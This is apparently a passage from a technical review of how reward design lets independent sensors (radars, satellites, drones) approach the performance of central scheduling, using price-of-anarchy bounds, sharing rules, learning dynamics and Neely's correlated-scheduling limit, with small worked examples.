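# Incentives for cooperation among independent sensors, compared with centralised management

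## The question, its terms and a small example

A sensor network is a group of devices, such as radars, cameras, drones or satellites, that observe the same scene and pool their measurements. Each device can usually observe only a small part of the scene at a time, so something has to decide which device looks where. In one arrangement, a single manager collects information from the whole network and tells every sensor where to look. In the other, each sensor chooses for itself. The designer gives each sensor a reward, a number that its software tries to maximise, and hopes that the separate choices will produce a good result for the group. The question is how close the second arrangement can come to the performance of the first when the sensors neither negotiate nor exchange plans. It involves game theory as much as engineering, and it matters most where radio links are slow, unreliable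 or use a lot of energy.

### What a sensor decides, and what a manager costs

The most familiar decision is where to look. *Active Sensing for Search and Tracking* (Varotto, Cenedese and Cavallaro, 2021) reviews platforms that can travel or only turn, and describes a conflict they all face. A platform cannot search for new targets while it follows a known one, and its estimates of the known targets grow less certain while it searches. In space surveillance, where telescopes and radars keep a catalogue of orbiting objects up to date, the choice is simpler. *VISTA* (Leiva-Vélez, Quiros and colleagues, 2026) lets each sensor either point at one object or stay idle at each step.

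A sensor may also decide when to measure. In *Mode Selection in Cognitive Radar Networks*, Howard, Shebert and colleagues (2023) study radar nodes that can either transmit pulses or listen silently for the target's own radio emissions. Listening saves power, makes the node harder for an adversary to detect and helps to identify the kind of target, but the node takes no radar measurement while it listens. A sensor may also decide when to report. Howard, Martone and Buehrer (2023), in *Timely Target Tracking*, cap how often each radar may send an update to the fusion centre (the computer that combines the radars' measurements), because the network shares crowded spectrum with other users.

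A manager is attractive because it can weigh all these choices together. Varotto and colleagues note that distributed methods do not always have guarantees as strong as those of central ones, since each unit works only from its own data and what its neighbours send. But a central station is a single point of failure and a bottleneck for messages, and its load grows with every sensor that joins. Leiva-Vélez and colleagues add that the manager's information about the network has to be both current and consistent, which is difficult when sensors' messages arrive late or out of step. A manager with old information may well point a sensor at a place the target has left.

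The number of possible joint assignments also grows quickly. With N targets and M sensors, each sensor has N + 1 options (one for each target, plus idling), so there are up to (N + 1)^M joint assignments before visibility and other limits rule some of them out. Two sensors and two targets give 9. Ten sensors and twenty targets give nearly 17 trillion, and 24 sensors and 20,000 objects give a number with more than a hundred digits. Leiva-Vélez and colleagues cite a scheduler, by Shtofenmakher and Balakrishnan, that handles a problem of roughly this last size because most pairings of sensor and object are impossible at any given moment. Central management can therefore still work at this scale, as long as it doesn't have to check every assignment.

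A harder limit applies when one sensor can cover several targets at once. Ramaswamy, Paccagnan and Marden (2017), in *Multiagent Coverage Problems*, recall that if all agents have the same options, the best fast central algorithms guarantee 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value. No algorithm whose running time grows polynomially with the problem's size can guarantee more unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. So even a central manager may fall short of the optimum.

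### Two sensors and two targets

Two identical sensors, A and B, can each watch one of two targets. The first target is worth 10 and the second 4. The system objective, W, is the number that the whole network should maximise. Here, W is the total value of the targets being watched, counting each target once even if both sensors watch it. A manager sends one sensor to each target and obtains 14.

Now suppose there is no manager, and each sensor's reward is the full value of the target it watches. Sensor A receives 10 for the first target and 4 for the second, whatever B does, and B's rewards are the same. Both choose the first target, so the network obtains 10.

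| A watches | B watches | W | A's reward | B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first | first | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| first | second | 14 | 10 | 4 |
| second | first | 14 | 4 | 10 |
| second | second | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Both sensors chose correctly as self-interested agents, which means only that each chooses whatever raises its own reward, whoever designed that reward. Drones that belong to one fire service can be self-interested in this sense. The loss comes from the reward, which gives each sensor 10 for a value that the network collects only once. The loss would be larger if the second target were worth 9, because both sensors would still watch the first and the network would obtain 10 out of a possible 19.

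Nguyen, White and Nguyen (2023), in *Social Optimum Equilibrium Selection for Distributed Multi-Agent Optimization*, found the same behaviour in simulation. They scattered 20 agents among 40 targets, then 40 among 80, drew the targets' values at random between 10 and 100, and let the agents learn from repeated play. When each agent maximised the value of its own target, the agents tended to converge on the most valuable one. The total value was so low that Nguyen and colleagues left this method out of their comparison.

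### Equilibrium, and two ways to price it

When both sensors watch the first target, their choices form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent gains by changing its own choice alone. Let a_i be agent i's choice, a_−i the choices of all the others, and U_i agent i's reward. The choices form an equilibrium if U_i(a_i, a_−i) ≥ U_i(b_i, a_−i) for every agent i and every alternative b_i.

Equilibria are used to predict where self-interested agents will end up, because many kinds of game have learning rules that lead to one. The most convenient kind is the potential game, in which a single function rises whenever any agent improves its own reward. With finitely many choices, these improvements must eventually stop at an equilibrium. If every agent receives W itself as its reward (a shared reward), then W is that function.

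The price of anarchy is W at the worst equilibrium divided by the best possible W, and the price of stability is W at the best equilibrium divided by that same maximum. Under full credit, the 10-and-4 example has only one equilibrium, so both ratios equal 10/14, or about 0.71.

The price of stability and the price of anarchy differ when a game has equilibria with different values of W. Suppose that B cannot see the target worth 4 but can see a third target, worth 1, and that both sensors receive the shared reward. A on the 4 and B on the 10 is an equilibrium with W = 14. A on the 10 and B on the 1 is also an equilibrium, with W = 11, because W drops to 10 if B alone moves and to 5 if A alone moves. The price of stability is now 1 and the price of anarchy is 11/14, about 0.79.

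In published work, the price of anarchy is often a guarantee for a whole family of problems. Paccagnan, Chandan and Marden (2018), in *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation*, take the worst case over every number of agents, set of targets and set of options, because a designer may have to fix the reward rule before knowing any of these. A guarantee of 0.5 means that every equilibrium of every problem in the family achieves at least half of the optimum. It does not predict how a typical network will perform.

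Some authors invert the ratio. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) puts the optimum in the numerator, so the price of anarchy is at least 1 and larger values are worse. The 0.71 in the example then becomes 1.4. With the ratio used here, 1 is perfect and lower values are worse.

Many of the guarantees require W to be submodular, or to have diminishing returns, meaning that adding a sensor to a group raises W by at least as much as adding it to any larger group that contains the first. Paccagnan and colleagues give a standard case in which each of k agents assigned to a target of value v succeeds with probability p, so the target contributes v(1 − (1 − p)^k). For v = 10 and p = 0.5, the first agent adds 5, the second 2.5 and the third 1.25. Setting p = 1 gives the rule of the 10-and-4 example, where a second sensor on the same target adds nothing.

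Agents can coordinate explicitly, by exchanging plans, bids or commands before they act, or implicitly, by relying on rewards, observation of one another or rules fixed in advance. A line of code that sends A to the first target and B to the second is implicit coordination, and it solves the example without any messages, provided the targets are the ones the programmer expected. Varotto and colleagues describe a less clear-cut case, in which the platforms share their measurements, and so hold the same map of likely target positions, but each plans alone. This still counts as implicit because they don't exchange plans.

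### Four causes of a gap

When sensors that choose for themselves do worse than a manager, their reward may favour the wrong choice, as full credit does in the example. If so, the remedy is a different reward. The two best-known alternatives are a sensor's marginal contribution (W with its action minus W without it) and an equal share of the value of each target it observes.

Missing information is a separate cause of duplicated work. A blind agent, one that cannot observe what the others have chosen, may duplicate their work even if its reward is W itself, because it cannot tell which target is free.

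The agents can also settle in a poor equilibrium. In the example with three targets, W can stay at 11 even if both sensors have the right reward and full information, because only a simultaneous move by both would raise it to 14. Nguyen and colleagues describe two wireless users who choose between two resources. The users obtain 8 megabits per second in total at one equilibrium and 10 at the other, and neither gains by leaving the worse one on their own.

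Lastly, the agents may fail to learn a good equilibrium, or may learn it only after the mission is over. In Nguyen and colleagues' task-assignment simulations, agents that learned from W itself had still not settled on fixed choices after 500 rounds.

Garrido-Merchán offers a way to tell some of these apart. The method attributes any gap up to the limit set by the price of anarchy to decentralisation itself, and anything beyond that to a failure of learning. Selecting a better equilibrium could recover the difference between the price of anarchy and the price of stability. The method works well if someone has computed both prices for the specific problem, but it is a weak test if the only guarantee available covers a whole family of problems. For example, a network that reaches 60% of the optimum satisfies a guarantee of 0.5, yet bad training may still account for all of its loss.

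### What "centralised" means in a comparison

Centralised management means that one decision-maker sees the whole network's information and assigns every sensor's action. The shortfall is the percentage by which a distributed policy falls below the centralised result on the same task. Papers do not all calculate this percentage from the same base. *Comparison of Centralized and Decentralized Approaches in Cooperative Coverage Problems* (2020) reports central control's advantage as 6.53% of the decentralised score, which is a shortfall of 6.1% when measured from the centralised score. The choice of base matters much less than what the central decision-maker actually was.

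The reference was sometimes a true optimum. *Federated Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Mobile Crowdsensing under Incomplete Information* (2026), which studies mobile devices that do sensing tasks for a platform, computes its reference with perfect knowledge of every battery, radio channel and task, including future ones, which no real manager could have. If a distributed method comes close to such a reference, that is strong evidence for the method. A large gap doesn't show whether any practicable manager would have done better.

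More often the central decision-maker is a heuristic, a rule that works well but has not been proved optimal. *Distributed Observation Scheduling and Sensor Fusion For Large Agile Constellations* (2026) applies a lightweight scheduler to all satellites and targets together and treats the result as an upper bound. Its decentralised version stays within 1% of that score. This is good evidence that splitting up the scheduler lowers the score only slightly, but it does not show how far both versions are below the optimum. In Howard and colleagues' work on updates, the fusion centre also uses a designed rule, a metric for picking radar nodes.

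The example with three targets shows how much this can hide. Suppose a manager assigns the sensors in turn, giving each the target that adds most at that moment. It puts A on the target worth 10, after which B can add only 1, for a total of 11. A distributed network stuck at its poor equilibrium also obtains 11, so its shortfall is zero against this manager but 21% against the optimum.

A third possibility is a learned controller, trained by trial and error to choose for all the sensors at once. It has to choose among up to (N + 1)^M joint assignments, and it may be badly trained. If the distributed sensors come close to it or beat it, the reason may be that the controller learned poorly.

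### Three views

Researchers who want to do without a full central manager have taken three views. The first, which draws on the work of Paccagnan and colleagues, is that well-designed rewards can bring self-interested sensors close enough to central performance to make a coordinator unnecessary. The second is that no reward can close the gap with central performance when sensors lack information about the rest of the network. The third is that a little communication helps more than a better reward. *Hybrid Cognition for Target Tracking in Cognitive Radar Networks* (Howard and Buehrer, 2023) provides much of the evidence for this third view.

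## The view that well-designed rewards can replace a coordinator

Researchers who hold the first view treat the failure of full credit in the 10-and-4 example as a design mistake. The same engineer usually writes the software for all the sensors and can choose a better reward. Around 2000, David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer, who worked at NASA, studied such groups, which they called "collectives". They asked which private rewards lead self-interested learners to raise a common objective. Jason Marden, Adam Wierman, Dario Paccagnan and others later developed this question into a branch of control engineering they call utility design. They look for the reward whose equilibria have the best guaranteed performance, then use a standard learning rule to bring the sensors to one of those equilibria.

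Radar engineers have practical reasons to want to do without a coordinator. In *Radar coordination and resource management in a distributed sensor network*, Weir and Sokol (2009) point out that an outside controller is uncertain of what each radar can do, and that a radar which also defends its own ship cannot hand over control. They claim that simple, well-constructed local rules let radars with a common picture of the tracks reach a globally optimal allocation "without direct coordination". The mathematics supports a weaker but still strong claim.

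### Rewarding each sensor for what it adds

In symbols, agent i's marginal-contribution reward is

U_i(a_i, a_−i) = W(a_i, a_−i) − W(∅, a_−i),

where ∅ means that agent i does nothing. If both sensors in the 10-and-4 example watch the first target, each receives 10 − 10 = 0, because the other sensor would have covered the target anyway. A sensor that moves to the second target receives 14 − 10 = 4. Once one of them has moved, neither gains by changing again, and the network obtains 14.

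Wolpert and Tumer called a version of this reward the "wonderful life utility", after the film in which a man sees his town as it would have been without him. *Fictitious play for cooperative action selection in robot teams* (Smyrnakis and Veres, 2018) defines it with a fixed reference action in place of ∅, because in some games players cannot choose to do nothing.

The main argument for the reward takes two lines. Suppose that agent i switches from a_i to b_i while the others stay as they are. The term W(∅, a_−i) contains only the others' choices, so it cancels:

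U_i(b_i, a_−i) − U_i(a_i, a_−i) = [W(b_i, a_−i) − W(∅, a_−i)] − [W(a_i, a_−i) − W(∅, a_−i)]

= W(b_i, a_−i) − W(a_i, a_−i).

When an agent moves, W changes by the same amount as the agent's reward, so the game is a potential game with W as its potential function. At the optimum, no agent can gain by moving, because that would raise W above its maximum. The optimum is therefore an equilibrium, and the price of stability is 1. This argument doesn't require W to have diminishing returns or any other special property.

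The shared reward has the same equilibria as the marginal contribution, since the two differ only by a term that the agent cannot influence. But the marginal contribution is often easier to calculate. When W counts each watched target once, a sensor's marginal contribution depends only on whether another sensor is watching its target, whereas W depends on every target in the network. The marginal contribution also removes much of the variation that the other sensors cause, which matters when neural networks have to learn from the reward.

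### Why every equilibrium reaches at least half of the optimum

A game can have many equilibria, and the argument so far concerns only the best one. In 2002, Adrian Vetta gave a guarantee for the others. If W is submodular, monotone (an extra observation never lowers it), and zero when nobody observes anything, then every equilibrium under the marginal-contribution reward achieves at least half of the best possible W. *Compensation Design* (2026) describes Vetta's work as a central reference point for the field.

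To prove it, let a be any equilibrium and o the optimal set of choices, and let a ∪ o be an imaginary situation in which every agent carries out both its choice in a and its choice in o.

1. Extra observations never lower W, so W(o) ≤ W(a ∪ o).
2. Start from a and add the optimal choices one at a time. Because of diminishing returns, each o_i adds no more than it would add to the smaller collection a_−i. Hence W(a ∪ o) − W(a) is at most the sum over all agents of W(o_i, a_−i) − W(∅, a_−i).
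3. Each term of that sum is the reward that agent i would receive if it switched to o_i. At an equilibrium no switch brings a gain, so each term is at most U_i(a), the agent's present reward.
4. These present rewards add up to at most W(a). If the agents join one after another, the amounts they add sum to W(a). An agent's reward is what it would add by joining last, which by diminishing returns is no more than what it adds in its actual place.

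Together the steps give W(o) ≤ W(a) + W(a), so W(a) is at least half of W(o).

A very small network shows that no better figure is possible for this reward. Sensor A can watch target 1 or target 2, each worth 1. Sensor B can watch only target 1 or stay idle. The best assignment has A watch target 2 and B watch target 1, for a total of 2. Suppose instead that A watches target 1 while B idles. A gains nothing by moving, because its reward on target 2 would also be 1. B gains nothing by joining A, because it would add nothing there, so the total stays at 1. The example requires that B can idle. If B had to watch target 1, A would contribute 0 there and would move to target 2. The same problem arises without a tie between the targets. If target 2 is worth 0.99, A strictly prefers target 1 while B idles, and the network obtains 1 out of a possible 1.99.

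The guarantee is better for unreliable sensors, because assigning several sensors to the same target wastes less when each one often fails. If each sensor on a target succeeds with probability p, Paccagnan and colleagues' formula for this reward gives a guarantee of 1/(1 + p), which is one half for perfect sensors, two thirds for p = 0.5 and 0.91 for p = 0.1.

The condition that W never falls excludes objectives that subtract the cost of observing. Balcan, Krehbiel and colleagues (2018), in *Near Optimality in Covering and Packing Games by Exposing Global Information*, study sensors that are either on or off. A sensor that is on has a running cost c, which is less than 1. A sensor that is off incurs a cost of 1 for each region that it could cover and no other sensor covers. If one central sensor can cover all of 10 regions and ten outer sensors can cover a different one each, the best arrangement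 switches on only the central sensor, at a total cost of c. But if only the ten outer sensors are on, no sensor can lower its own cost by switching, and the total cost is 10c.

In this game each sensor's incentive equals its marginal contribution to the objective, which is the number of covered regions minus the running costs. For c = 0.9, the objective is 9.1 at the optimum and 1 at the poor equilibrium, which is 11% of the best value. The first step of the proof fails because extra sensors can now lower W. Balcan and colleagues show that, in general, the ratio of the worst equilibrium's cost to the optimal cost can grow in proportion to the number of sensors.

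### Sharing rules and the 63% guarantee

A different reward can guarantee more than half in covering problems, where W counts the value of each watched target once. When j sensors watch a target of value v, each receives v × f(j), with f(1) = 1. Full credit sets f(j) = 1 for every j. Marginal contribution sets f(j) = 0 when two or more sensors watch the target, and the equal-share reward sets f(j) = 1/j. A sensor can use any of these rules if it knows which targets it can watch, what they are worth and how many sensors are watching each.

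Ramaswamy and colleagues worked out the price of anarchy for all rules in which f never increases. If at most k sensors can choose the same target, it equals 1/(1 + χ), where χ is the largest of these k numbers:

- j × f(j) − f(j + 1), for each j from 1 to k − 1;
- (k − 1) × f(k).

The first expression is large when f drops so steeply that sensors stay away from an occupied target even where their arrival would free another sensor for better work, as in the A-and-B example. The second is large when f drops so slowly that sensors crowd together, as in the 10-and-4 example. For marginal contribution, χ is 1, which again gives a guarantee of one half. For equal sharing, χ is 1 − 1/k, so the guarantee is 2/3 when at most two sensors can meet on a target, 3/5 when at most three can, and close to one half when many can.

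In 2009 the computer scientist Martin Gairing found the rule that makes χ as small as possible. It makes all k numbers equal. If c stands for 1/((k − 1) × (k − 1)!), the rule is

f(j) = (j − 1)! × [c + 1/j! + … + 1/(k − 1)!] / [c + 1/1! + … + 1/(k − 1)!],

where the sum in the upper bracket is empty for j = k. For k = 2 this gives f(2) = 1/2, which is equal sharing, with its guarantee of 2/3. For k = 3 the values are 1, 3/7 and 2/7 and the guarantee is 7/11, or about 0.636. As k grows, the guarantee settles at 1 − 1/e, about 0.632.

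For k = 10, two sensors on the same target each receive 41.8% of the target's value, while ten sensors each receive 6.5%, or only 65% in total. Paccagnan and colleagues show that equal sharing is the only rule of this type whose rewards always add up to W. That would be a strong argument for equal sharing if the rewards were money. Here they are numbers in the sensors' software, and Ramaswamy and colleagues see no reason to require that they add up to W.

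Gairing's guarantee is the strongest single piece of evidence for this view. It equals the highest guarantee that any fast central algorithm can offer when all agents have the same options, and it still holds when their options differ. The designer therefore loses nothing in the worst-case guarantee by letting the sensors choose for themselves. Paccagnan and colleagues extended the method to other objectives with diminishing returns, for which linear programming can find the best reward rule. In their calculations for up to 20 agents, the best rule had a higher guarantee than the best general-purpose central algorithm. This is consistent with the limit on central algorithms, because that limit covers all submodular objectives, while the reward rules use the fact that these objectives can be separated by target.

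All of this assumes that every sensor can count the other sensors covering its targets. Singh and Brown (2026) prove in *Deriving the Pure Price of Anarchy for Networked Resource Allocation Games* that if even one sensor cannot observe one other, no reward can guarantee more than half of the optimal value in covering problems.

### The trade-off between the worst and the best equilibrium

Equal sharing fixes the problem in the A-and-B example. With A on target 1 and B idle, B can now earn 1/2 by joining A. A's reward then falls to 1/2, so A moves to target 2, where it earns 1, and the network's total reaches 2.

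The same reward fails in the 10-and-4 example. If both sensors watch the first target, each receives 5. A sensor that left for the second would receive 4, so both stay and the network obtains 10. Even if a manager first placed one sensor on each target, the sensor on the second would move to the first, since 5 exceeds 4. Marginal contribution has the opposite results. It brings the 10-and-4 network to 14 but can leave A and B at 1.

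Ramaswamy and colleagues proved that no rule of the form v × f(j), where f never increases, avoids this trade-off. If the price of stability is 1, the price of anarchy can be at most 1/2. If the price of anarchy is 1 − 1/e, the price of stability can be no higher than that, so in some problems even the best equilibrium falls 37% short of the optimum.

If at most two sensors can choose the same target, the designer sets only one number, x = f(2), the fraction of the target's value that each sensor receives when two share it. The price of stability is 1/(1 + x), since two sensors will stay together on a target worth 10 whenever the alternative is worth less than 10x. The price of anarchy is 1/(1 + max(x, 1 − x)). Raising x from 0 to 1/3 to 1/2 lowers the price of stability from 1 to 0.75 to 2/3, but raises the price of anarchy from 1/2 to 0.6 to 2/3.

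Equal sharing also leaves some losses of the A-and-B kind in longer chains. Suppose targets 1 to 4 are worth 1, 1, 1/2 and 1/4. Sensor 1 can watch target 1 or 2, sensor 2 can watch target 2 or 3, and sensor 3 can watch target 3 or 4. If each sensor watches the higher-numbered of its two targets, W is 1.75. No sensor gains by switching, because sensor 1 would still get 1, and sensors 2 and 3 would each get half of a target worth twice their current one. The optimum is 2.5, reached when each sensor watches its lower-numbered target.

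Ramaswamy and colleagues get around the theorem by giving the sensors extra information. Each sensor compares the most valuable unwatched target within its own reach with the most valuable unwatched target within reach of the sensors linked to it. (Sensors are linked if one could watch the other's present target, directly or through a chain of such pairs.) If the first is at least as valuable as the second, the sensor applies marginal contribution. Otherwise, it applies Gairing's rule. In the A-and-B example, B has no unwatched target within reach, but A could watch target 2. B therefore applies Gairing's rule and joins target 1, and A moves away. This switching rule has both the best price of anarchy and a price of stability of 1. However, information about unwatched targets has to pass along the chain, so the result also supports the view that a little communication is worth having.

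| Reward | W for A and B (best 2) | W for 10 and 4 (best 14) | Price of anarchy, many sensors | Price of stability, many sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | 1 or 2 | 14 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Equal share | 2 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Gairing's rule | 2 | 10 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Switching rule | 2 | 14 | 0.63 | 1 |

Without the extra information, the right reward depends on how the sensors learn. Gairing's rule is safer if they may stop at any equilibrium, while marginal contribution is better if they can find the best equilibrium.

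### How sensors reach an equilibrium

The simplest learning rule is best reply, in which the sensors take turns picking the option with the highest reward given what the others are currently doing. Paccagnan and colleagues note that for all rewards of the form v × f(j), this process reaches an equilibrium after finitely many rounds. But Balcan and colleagues point out that in potential games the time this takes can grow exponentially with the number of players. Best reply also stops at the first equilibrium it reaches, so the price of anarchy is the only guarantee on the result.

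Taking turns requires an agreed order. Without one, the sensors can keep switching targets together. Suppose both sensors in the 10-and-4 example are rewarded by marginal contribution and start on the first target. If they move at the same moment, both go to the second target, and because the first is then free, both go back. Bogdanović, Driessen and Yarovoy (2017), in *Track selection in Multifunction Radars*, avoid such cycles by letting each radar change its choice only with some probability. If that probability is one half, the two sensors in the example take two rounds on average to separate.

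Log-linear learning, which Lawrence Blume introduced in 1993, can find the best equilibrium. One sensor at a time, drawn at random, chooses option a_i with a probability proportional to exp(U_i(a_i, a_−i)/τ). The temperature τ sets how often the sensor makes a choice that lowers its own reward. In a potential game with potential φ, the long-run share of time the sensors spend at joint choice a is proportional to exp(φ(a)/τ). Marginal-contribution rewards make φ equal to W, so at low temperatures the sensors spend nearly all their time at the optimum. Ramaswamy and colleagues cite such learning rules as a reason to study the price of stability.

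A lower temperature keeps the sensors at the optimum for more of the time in the long run, but they can take longer to reach it. In the earlier example with three targets, the pair can be stuck at W = 11, with A on the 10 and B on the 1. The easiest way out is for B to move to the 10, where it adds nothing, after which A gains by moving to the 4. At temperature 1, B makes this losing move on 27% of its turns, and in the long run the pair spends 94% of its time at the optimum. At temperature 0.2, the long-run figure is above 99.99%, but B makes the move only about once in 150 turns. If the way out requires a larger loss D, the wait grows roughly as exp(D/τ), where τ is the temperature.

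Under both best reply and log-linear learning, a sensor has to know what rewards its other options would bring, which requires knowing what the other sensors are doing. Payoff-based rules remove this requirement. In a version of log-linear learning that Marden and Jeff Shamma published in 2012, a sensor uses only its own past choices and rewards. It usually repeats its last choice, but occasionally it tries another option at random, compares the two rewards, and chooses between the two options with log-linear probabilities. If these experiments are rare enough and the temperature is low enough, the sensors still spend most of their time at the joint choice with the highest potential.

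The comparison is useful only if the other sensors have not changed in the meantime, so experiments have to be rare. If each of 20 sensors experiments in 1% of rounds, none of the other 19 experiments in about 83% of rounds, but a sensor with five alternatives needs about 500 rounds to make five trials. The radars that Bogdanović and colleagues simulated scan every quarter of a second. In 500 scans, the fastest of their targets would travel more than 60 km, and the scene is only about 20 km wide. Payoff-based rules therefore suit fixed cameras and slow changes much better than they suit tracking. They also still require some information about the other sensors, because something has to calculate the reward. A sensor rewarded with its marginal contribution needs a figure that depends on what the others did, even if it never learns their choices.

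### Sensing applications

Weather observation is an unusually clean test because exhaustive search could find the true optimum. In *Efficient Sensor Network Planning Method Using Approximate Potential Game*, Lee, Park and Choi (2017) placed nine mobile sensors in a simplified, chaotic model of the northern hemisphere's weather. Each sensor chose one of six positions in its own region, giving about 10 million combinations. The objective was mutual information, the amount by which the measurements reduce uncertainty about the weather in a chosen area two and a half days later. Each sensor's reward was its marginal contribution, the information its own measurement added to the others'.

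The sensors learned by joint strategy fictitious play. At each stage, a sensor calculates the average reward each of its options would have brought against the other sensors' choices in all earlier stages, then picks the option with the highest average. Lee and colleagues added inertia, which means that a sensor sometimes keeps its old choice even when another looks better. They did this because the process with inertia provably ends at an equilibrium. Smyrnakis and Veres warn that ordinary fictitious play, the older method on which this one is based, can converge very slowly because each player treats the others' strategies as fixed.

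| Method | Information, first region | Shortfall | Information, second region | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True optimum | 1.6222 | 0 | 1.7563 | 0 |
| Game, all choices known | 1.6162 | 0.4% | 1.7479 | 0.5% |
| Game, correlated sensors' choices known | 1.5928 | 1.8% | 1.7519 | 0.3% |
| Game, nearby sensors' choices known | 1.4393 | 11.3% | 1.7026 | 3.1% |
| Each sensor chooses once, in sequence | 1.4301 | 11.8% | 1.6959 | 3.4% |

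These results are far above the guarantee of one half, which may not apply here because mutual information need not have diminishing returns in this problem. The advantage over a single pass in sequence depended on which other sensors' choices each sensor knew. Most of it disappeared when a sensor knew only the choices of sensors within two communication links, but most of it remained when the sensor knew the choices of those whose measurements were most informative alongside its own. In a second test, with six sensors tracking two targets, the game beat the single pass by less than half a percent.

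A larger simulation, with satellites, gave similar results. *On Game Based Distributed Decision Approach for Multi-agent Optimal Coverage Problem* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2024) simulated 24 satellites in one low orbit that watched Shanghai for a day after two of them had failed. Each working satellite could shift its position along the orbit by up to 15 degrees. Its reward was the time it could see the city while its neighbours could not, minus a penalty for the energy it used to move. This reward equals the satellite's marginal contribution to the group's total viewing time minus energy use. In each round, only the satellite with the most to gain in its neighbourhood moved, so neighbours never moved at the same time.

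The distributed method scored 9,184.3 in 6.7 seconds of computing, 0.8% below the 9,260.5 that a central search reached in 1,176.9 seconds. Part of the speed difference came from a faster solver, which works only when each satellite has a single number to choose. Using the central search's solver, the distributed method took 23.7 seconds and scored 9,172.7. The central search was itself a heuristic, and Feng and colleagues promise only a local optimum for their own method. The guarantee of one half does not cover this problem because of the energy charge.

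It is difficult to use either study as evidence that rewards can replace coordination, because both systems coordinate explicitly by exchanging plans before acting. The weather sensors need one another's tentative choices at every stage, and the satellites send their neighbours both their planned positions and their possible gains. The studies support the narrower claim that a good reward can replace the central optimiser, provided that the sensors can keep communicating while they search.

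The radars of Bogdanović and colleagues come closer to the original claim, since they share measurements after each scan but do not negotiate. In the main test, three radars track five targets, and each can take two measurements per scan. All three receive the same reward, the total reduction in the uncertainty of the five tracks. Each radar counts how many measurements each target received in the last scan. Then, with a probability of one half, it moves a measurement from a target with many to one with few or, if the numbers are nearly even, to one it can measure more accurately. *Track Selection in Multifunction Radars for Multi-Target Tracking* (Bogdanović, Driessen and Yarovoy, 2016) describes an earlier form of the game that also penalised every radar for each target that nobody tracked.

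A central search over this small problem has to consider 5^6, or 15,625, allocations, while the work of the distributed rule grows only in proportion to radars × measurements × targets, here 30. With 15 targets and six measurements per radar, the central search has to consider about 10^21 allocations. In graphs by Bogdanović and colleagues, the distributed radars' tracking errors are close to those of the central allocation. If all measurements are equally good, every evenly balanced allocation is both an equilibrium and an optimum, and the price of anarchy is 1. As the accuracy of the measurements becomes more uneven, it matters more which radar watches which target, and the gap between the distributed and central results widens.

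When radars see only some of the targets, receive information from only some of the other radars or differ in which targets are relevant to them, the game may no longer have an ordinary equilibrium. Here Bogdanović and colleagues use regret matching, in which a radar switches to another option with a probability proportional to how much more it would have earned if it had made that switch every time in the past. Over time the radars' joint behaviour approaches a correlated equilibrium, a pattern of choices in which no radar gains by consistently replacing one of its choices with another. With six radars that each saw four of five targets, regret matching came closer to the result of an exhaustive central search than best reply did. It needs more computing than best reply because each radar has to calculate what every alternative would have earned.

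## The view that missing information leaves a gap no reward can close

Almost all the rewards in the previous section require each sensor to know how many others are watching its target. Researchers who hold the second view study what happens when sensors lack this information. The clearest cases involve sensors that all pursue the same goal, because their incentives then can't be the cause of any loss.

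### Two sensors with one goal

Neely (2013), in *Distributed Stochastic Optimization via Correlated Scheduling*, studied battery-powered sensors that report to a fusion centre and all act to maximise the same number. In the main example, which has two sensors, sensor 1 observes an event in each time slot with probability 3/4 and sensor 2 with probability 1/2, independently of each other and of earlier slots. Each then decides whether to report. Sensor 1 is the more trusted source, so its report of an event is worth 1 and sensor 2's is worth 1/2. The total for a slot cannot exceed 1, so sensor 2's report adds nothing when sensor 1 has also reported an event. Each report uses one unit of power, and each sensor may use at most 1/3 of a unit per slot on average. Neither sensor has information about what the other has observed or whether it will report.

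A manager who sees both observations obtains 0.5 per slot. This is the maximum possible, because each sensor can report in only a third of the slots, and 1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/2. The manager achieves this by never letting both sensors report in the same slot. For example, when both observe an event, it has sensor 2 report five times out of nine and otherwise keeps both silent.

Without a manager, each sensor could toss its own weighted coin to decide whether to report an event. If sensor 1 reports 4/9 of its events and sensor 2 reports 2/3, they use up both power budgets. But both then report in 1/9 of the slots, and each such collision wastes 1/2, so the average falls to 4/9.

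The sensors do better if they agree on a timetable beforehand. In a cycle of nine slots, only sensor 1 is on duty for the first three, only sensor 2 for the next five, and both for the last one. A sensor on duty reports any event it observes. Collisions can happen only in the ninth slot, and the average rises to 23/48, or about 0.479. A pseudorandom sequence (numbers that look random but both sensors can reproduce) works equally well if it selects the three kinds of slot in the same proportions.

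| Rule | Share of slots with a collision | Value per slot | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | 0 | 0.500 | 0 |
| Timetable or shared random sequence | 1/24 | 0.479 | 4.2% |
| Separate coin tosses | 1/9 | 0.444 | 11.1% |

Neely proves that no distributed rule can beat 0.479. A rule is distributed if each sensor's action is a fixed function of its own current observation and some common information X that is independent of the current observations. This definition is broad, because X can contain a timetable, a shared random number, or a complete record of what both sensors observed and did in every earlier slot. X can also contain one sensor's private coin toss, which the other sensor ignores.

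For this example, the proof only requires counting slots. Given X, each sensor is either on duty or off duty, since a report without an event only wastes power. Sensor 1 has enough power to be on duty in 4/9 of the slots and sensor 2 in 6/9. These add up to 10/9, so sensors that use their full budgets must be on duty together in at least 1/9 of the slots. In 3/8 of those slots both observe an event, and 1/2 is wasted. The loss is therefore at least 1/9 × 3/8 × 1/2 = 1/48. Resting sensor 2 in these slots would lose more than it saved, because sensor 2 is sometimes the only one to observe an event, and resting sensor 1 would lose even more.

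A reward can change which rule a sensor follows, but the bound covers every rule, so no reward can recover the last 4%. The size of the gap depends on the power budgets. If each sensor could use only 0.3 units per slot, sensor 1 could take two slots in every five and sensor 2 the other three. They would never collide, and their average of 0.45 would equal the manager's best. With unlimited power, both sensors would report every event, and a manager could not improve on that. The gap appears when the sensors have more power than they need to take turns but not enough to report every event.

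Finding the best rule also gets harder as observations become more detailed. If each of two sensors grades what it sees on a ten-point scale and then either reports or stays silent, there are 2^20 (about a million) joint rules to choose from. Neely shows that if the two sensors' observations are independent and a higher grade never makes reporting less attractive, it is enough to consider rules in which each sensor reports whenever its grade reaches a certain threshold. That leaves 121 joint rules.

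### What sensors can settle in advance

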